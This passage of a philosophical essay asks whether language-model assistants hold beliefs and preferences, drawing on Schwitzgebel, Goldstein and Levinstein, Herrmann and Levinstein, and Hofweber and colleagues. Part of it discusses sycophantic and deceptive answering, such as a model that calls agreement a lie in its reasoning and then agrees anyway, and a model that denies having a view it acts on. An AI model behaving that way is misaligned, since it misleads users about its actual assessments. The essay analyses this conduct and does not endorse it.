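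Attributing beliefs to an agent is useful only if the agent lasts long enough for some of its answers to predict others. A defender could divide the conversation further and treat every reply as a new agent, but that description would fit any series of answers, including one produced by tossing coins.

The other defence is that the underlying system is stable. It might always have the same aim, such as pleasing the user, and give different replies because different users want to hear different things. Goldstein and Levinstein say the varying answers would then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this description quite well, since it called agreement a lie in its reasoning and then agreed anyway.

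A wish to please can't explain an option-order effect. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever option was labelled "A", and neither answer was more pleasing to the user. An interpretationist could treat the effect as noise, like a person's slip of the tongue, but would then have to stop claiming that GPT-4o preferred either option.

This defence has a more serious limit. Suppose Claude gave Sanders the answer it expected him to like. To explain this, we'd need to say that Claude wanted to please him and had some beliefs about his politics, but not that it had any belief about data centres. An assistant could have many beliefs about its users and still have no opinion on anything they ask about. The defence may therefore show that the assistant has a mind without showing that it holds the opinion it states. To call the answer a lie, we'd need separate evidence that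 Claude believed something else.

### Whether ascribing beliefs predicts behaviour

An interpretationist can also ask whether ascribing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's different outputs fit a single underlying state of belief. It finds that describing models this way isn't necessarily useful for early ones but predicts the behaviour of highly capable ones well. The paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. An interpretationist can't easily agree with the sceptic, because on the interpretationist view there is little more to belief than being predictable and explicable in this way.

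Predictions could succeed overall and still fail on some topics, since a model could easily be coherent about geography but incoherent about euthanasia. Predictions about contested topics may also need to account for the model's policy on what to say in a given situation. For example, a model that picks REST may argue for GraphQL when asked to.

Goldstein and Levinstein see coding agents as striking new evidence about whether AI systems have beliefs and preferences. A coding agent divides a job into steps, runs tests and changes its plan when something fails. It's natural to say that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the program to work. But its goals come from the user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last.

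Goldstein and Levinstein also cite an argument by the philosopher Raphaël Millière that current alignment methods produce only shallow dispositions, meaning tendencies that depend on the prompt rather than an ability to deliberate about which norm should take priority when norms conflict. An agent's apparent goals may then be a patchwork from pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request. This is a good reason to doubt that an assistant has a unified set of values, but a weaker reason to doubt that it holds a narrow belief, such as where the bug is in a coding task, if it keeps acting on that belief throughout the task.

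### Mixed patterns

Dispositionalists hold that an assistant has a belief if it has enough of the tendencies that make up that belief. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert needn't be outgoing at every party, and some people are outgoing at work but withdrawn at home. Schwitzgebel treats mixed patterns like this as in-between cases, where neither a plain "yes" nor "no" is right.

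Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, the kind that doesn't require consciousness, demand much more than a steady answer to one question. The model should also state the claim when it bears on other topics, rarely deny it or profess ignorance, and draw the obvious conclusions from it. When asked in March 2025 which element is two to the right of manganese on the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first said iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel says it probably isn't right to ascribe a belief* to a model that answers like this.

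His conditions are deliberately imprecise, but they suggest verdicts on patterns like those that researchers have found:

| Pattern | Plausible verdict |
|---|---|
| Keeps one position across wordings and tasks, but doesn't state it when giving political advice | Belief*, with an excuse for the silence |
| Gives the same answer whenever someone asks, but ignores it in related tasks | In-between case |
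| Picks the same side about 70% of the time in every wording and order | In-between case, with a real lean |
| Keeps its answer through a few objections, but not through twenty | Belief* for many purposes, though a fragile one |
| Picks whichever option comes first | No belief* about that question |

The excuse in the first row is as good as that of the person who keeps quiet about a friend's dungarees. But a defender could find an excuse for every failure, so we can check whether the view reappears once the interfering factor is gone. A position that an assistant hides when giving advice but reveals in forced choices passes this test. An assistant that always picks the first option fails it, because averaging its answers over both orders of the options gives an even split, so there is no view left to excuse.

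Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing belief* when doing so is good enough for the purpose. A 90% lean may be enough if you only want to predict an assistant's first reply, but far too weak if you need it to keep its view while someone spends an hour trying to change its mind. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about an assistant's behaviour and still disagree about whether it "believes" something.

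### Four criteria for an internal belief

On representationalism, unstable replies matter only for what they reveal about the states that produce them. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation of truth is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions to which the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it obeys logic and probability, and stays the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
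- **Uniformity:** it takes the same form across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to write.

To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain, then altering its internal state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably relying on that state.

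Rewording tests are most directly relevant to coherence. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. But the coherence criterion applies to the model's internal state rather than to its reply. If a rewording changes only the reply, the representation may still be coherent, and the doubt is about whether the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this doubt when they ask whether representations that don't stably guide behaviour across prompts can count as beliefs.

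However, a belief can influence a reply without appearing in it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a model deceive people as well as inform them. So when a model's reply contradicts its internal representation, researchers need to know whether the model ignored that representation or used it to determine what not to say.

The criteria concern beliefs at a single time, so a reversal under pushback does not necessarily show that a model lacks beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change over time, though they suggest it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation. As the criteria stand, a model whose representation reversed after "You are wrong" could have held one belief before the objection and the opposite after it.

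Some apparent incoherence may come from the probe rather than the model. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had classified common facts with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes may have been detecting something other than truth. If so, the fall shows little about what the models believed.

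Like truth probes, the accuracy criterion is hard to apply to opinions. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from tests of accuracy. Researchers would have to find a representation that works on settled facts and then assume it also works on contested questions, which is risky given the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found.

Even a representation that met all four criteria might be an acceptance rather than a belief, as Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Acceptance is the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as settled for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent when preparing the defence, but not when deciding whether to lend the client money. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the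 same from one context to another, while acceptances depend on what is at stake.

Acceptance is a promising description of some unstable answers, because an assistant may adopt a position for one task without holding it generally. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance, and that researchers need to watch behaviour in many settings. Researchers could keep the evidence about a car ban fixed and vary only the stakes, then do the reverse. If the assistant's position changed with the stakes alone, it would look more like acceptance than belief.

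### Whether models ought to be coherent

The demand for coherence may not apply to language models at all. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break a norm that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it.

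Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is defective if it's false. Imagination is different, since someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake. In pretraining, developers adjust a model to match its training text, whether or not that text is true. The text is full of contradictions, so a pretrained model that contradicts itself may be doing what it was trained to do. But post-training can reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this can make truth the standard for some of the model's internal states, which can then be beliefs and ought to be coherent.

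This gives defenders of AI belief another answer to the argument from instability. An assistant that contradicts itself may have beliefs but be irrational. But Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the argument, that human raters can reward only what they think is true. Post-training is tied even less closely to truth for opinions, because on contested policy it may reward neutrality or agreement instead. By this argument, there is a stronger case that an assistant believes Paris is the capital of France than that it believes a moratorium on data centres would be a mistake.

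To measure how strongly a model believes a claim p, Hofweber and colleagues propose

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of replies that say yes to "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for replies that say no. Refusals drop out. If a model says yes 30% of the time, says no 10% of the time and otherwise declines to answer, its credence (degree of belief) is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

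A coherent believer's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. The philosopher James Joyce explains why anyone who aims at truth should care about this. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 in "the bridge is safe" and also 0.3 in "the bridge is not safe". Exactly one of these claims is true, so the squared errors add up to 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, whichever it is. Raising both credences to 0.5 would reduce the total to 0.50. The model's incoherent credences are therefore further from the truth than they need to be, whether or not the bridge is safe.

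However, the formula can misclassify a habit of speech as a belief, because some models favour the word "no", and that bias alone could produce both 0.3s.

Hofweber and colleagues don't think that norms about changing beliefs, such as Bayes' rule, apply to present language models, because it's unclear what would count as evidence for a model. If they are right, an assistant that gives in to "You are wrong" doesn't violate any norm of rational belief revision. Goldstein and Levinstein disagree, since models learn from the prompt and can update their beliefs during a conversation. Their view seems to fit today's assistants better. Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from one another by talking, and it isn't obvious why a user's message or a search result couldn't also give an assistant evidence.

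### Beliefs in fragments

People can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. In a 1982 paper, the philosopher David Lewis recalled thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He said his beliefs were fragmented, and different fragments guided him in different situations. Stalnaker also argued that one person can have several separate belief states. Andy Egan later argued that fragmentation isn't always a defect, because some ways of forming beliefs work better in a divided mind than in a unified one.

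Fragmentation could explain some of the instability in assistants. When GPT-4o-mini gives opposite answers about the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkish, the language might determine which of two fragments guides the answer. This explanation treats the model as a single believer that ought to resolve the conflict, unlike the proposal that each conversation is a separate agent.

"Fragment" is only a label unless each fragment has content that shapes a range of answers. The Greek-language fragment should produce answers that support Greece however someone words the question in Greek, and should also influence answers about fishing rights or history. An option-order effect can't meet this condition, because a "fragment" that produced a preference for cars over money only when the car came first would have no consequences for anything else.

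Another difference between Lewis and an assistant is that he could correct his beliefs for good once he noticed the inconsistency. If a user showed GPT-4o-mini both of its answers, it might settle on one, but the next conversation would begin with the same two fragments.

### The network, the character or the conversation

An assistant's opinions could belong to the model's trained weights, to the assistant character that post-training creates, or only to a single conversation.

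Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to argue that a model may not be committed to anything behind its words. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits. If the user asks it to regenerate that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it can't have had one object in mind all along.

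*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* turned this game into an experiment in which models secretly chose a target and answered a user's guesses. Their targets shifted from turn to turn unless the prompt stated the target. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a model could easily avoid this by writing its choice down in hidden notes. Assistants that reason privately before they reply could do this if the notes stay available in later turns.

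Opinions may be different from the secret objects in twenty questions. Nothing in a model's training makes a teapot the right object to think of, so the model has no reason to settle on one before it has to. But if a user regenerates the answer to a question about the capital of France a hundred times, it will be Paris every time, so something fixed the answer before the reply began. Opinions can be tested the same way. If an assistant opposes a moratorium in every regenerated reply, its training and the prompt had already settled its answer. If it does so in six replies out of ten, they had given it at most a leaning. The twenty-questions case therefore shows that a model can talk as if it had made up its mind when it hasn't, but it doesn't show that a model never has.

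The network itself probably doesn't hold opinions, because the same weights can simulate Darwin, a flat-Earther and a helpful assistant. It might still hold some of the information that these characters share. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights could store standing representations, while the activations in a conversation could carry the ones in use at that moment. Similarly, a person knows their own address even when they aren't thinking about it.

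A single conversation is a better candidate for the holder of a belief or preference when the user has supplied the goal or the facts, as in a chess game. But when a view appears in thousands of fresh conversations, they hold it only in the sense that thousands of short-lived agents happen to agree. The assistant character is the more natural holder of such views, and it is what most people mean when they ask what Claude thinks. If the character is the holder, different answers in two ordinary conversations count as instability, but answers given while playing Darwin don't.

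This choice makes the character's boundaries important. When a long conversation leads an assistant to call itself a god, its beliefs may have changed, or a different character may have replaced it. A defender who says the character was replaced should point to signs other than the embarrassing answers, such as changes in its name, manner and answers to unrelated questions.

### Firmness that comes from training

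Developers can train an assistant to give steadier answers, and the origin of that steadiness doesn't seem to stop it from counting towards belief. Schwitzgebel holds that a believer's history is irrelevant as long as the right dispositions are present. People also owe many of their firmest views to an upbringing they didn't choose.

Hofweber and colleagues partly agree. They say that training a model to hold a new belief isn't a rational process for the model, because the change comes from outside and isn't a response to reasons. But the new belief should still cohere with the model's other beliefs afterward. If developers train an assistant never to deny that the Earth is round, it should also predict that a ship will disappear hull first over the horizon. An assistant that kept repeating "the Earth is round" but got the ship wrong would have learned to produce the sentence without believing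 it.

Stability isn't enough for belief, because a road sign always displays the same message but believes nothing. Hofweber and colleagues similarly note that a dictionary or tracks in the snow can inform us without knowing anything. A believer also has to use what it believes and, as Helton argued, be able to revise it. Researchers looking for core beliefs that no pressure can shift therefore shouldn't require those beliefs to be impossible to revise.

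Training can also make an assistant consistently deny having an opinion, even if it has one. Developers might train an assistant to say "I don't have a view on abortion" in every conversation, but that statement could still be false if the assistant consistently favoured one side when it gave advice.

### Why preferences need a separate answer

Preferences can't be correct or incorrect in the way that beliefs can be true or false. An assistant that says Madrid is the capital of France has made a mistake, but one that prefers eggs to waffles hasn't, even if it preferred waffles yesterday. The argument that post-training makes truth the standard for an assistant's internal states therefore can't show that it has preferences. The relevant test is whether its apparent preferences fit together and guide its choices.

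Cappelen and Dever argue that language models do have desires. According to Friedman and Duede, they rely on a theory on which a system needs to meet enough of a list of conditions, but not all of them. A system that desires something is typically disposed to:

- do what it believes will bring it about
- take pleasure in its seeming to happen
- believe that it's good
- attend to reasons for having it
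- notice information that bears on it

An assistant could meet some of these conditions but not others. If it said it liked discussing consciousness, chose that topic when it could and steered other conversations towards it, it would meet several, even though its capacity for pleasure is in doubt. If it said the same thing but chose other topics, its statement alone would be weak evidence of a preference.

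Order effects are weaker evidence against an assistant having preferences than against it having beliefs about facts, because an assistant that picks whichever option comes first may have no preference between them, which is normal. Answers that change with context can still express preferences, since an assistant could sensibly prefer short answers when it writes code and long ones when it discusses novels.

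Giving way to a bare objection is harder to excuse. A user who rejects an assistant's answer about medicine may know more than the assistant, but a user who says "No, you prefer eggs" has hardly any evidence about what the assistant prefers. If the assistant agrees at once, it may never have had the preference, or it may care more about agreeing with the user than about eggs or waffles. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by letting it choose between eggs and waffles later, in a task the user doesn't see, with the earlier exchange still in the conversation.

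An assistant could also have beliefs without having many preferences. Interpretationists can't fully separate the two, since they use each to identify the other. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might represent truths and use them to write successfully even if it has no desires. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, because even representationalists generally expect beliefs to work together with desires.

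Such desires can come from the task a user sets. A coding agent told to fix a program pursues that goal through many steps, and Goldstein and Levinstein worry that the goal belongs to the user rather than the agent. But people also take on goals from others, and an accountant who wants a client's books to balance really does want them to. If the agent keeps pursuing the goal when one method fails and chooses other methods that serve it, we have a fair case for ascribing a temporary desire to the agent. This wouldn't show that the agent enjoys programming or would choose it over poetry, because it would have to show those preferences when nobody had set the task.
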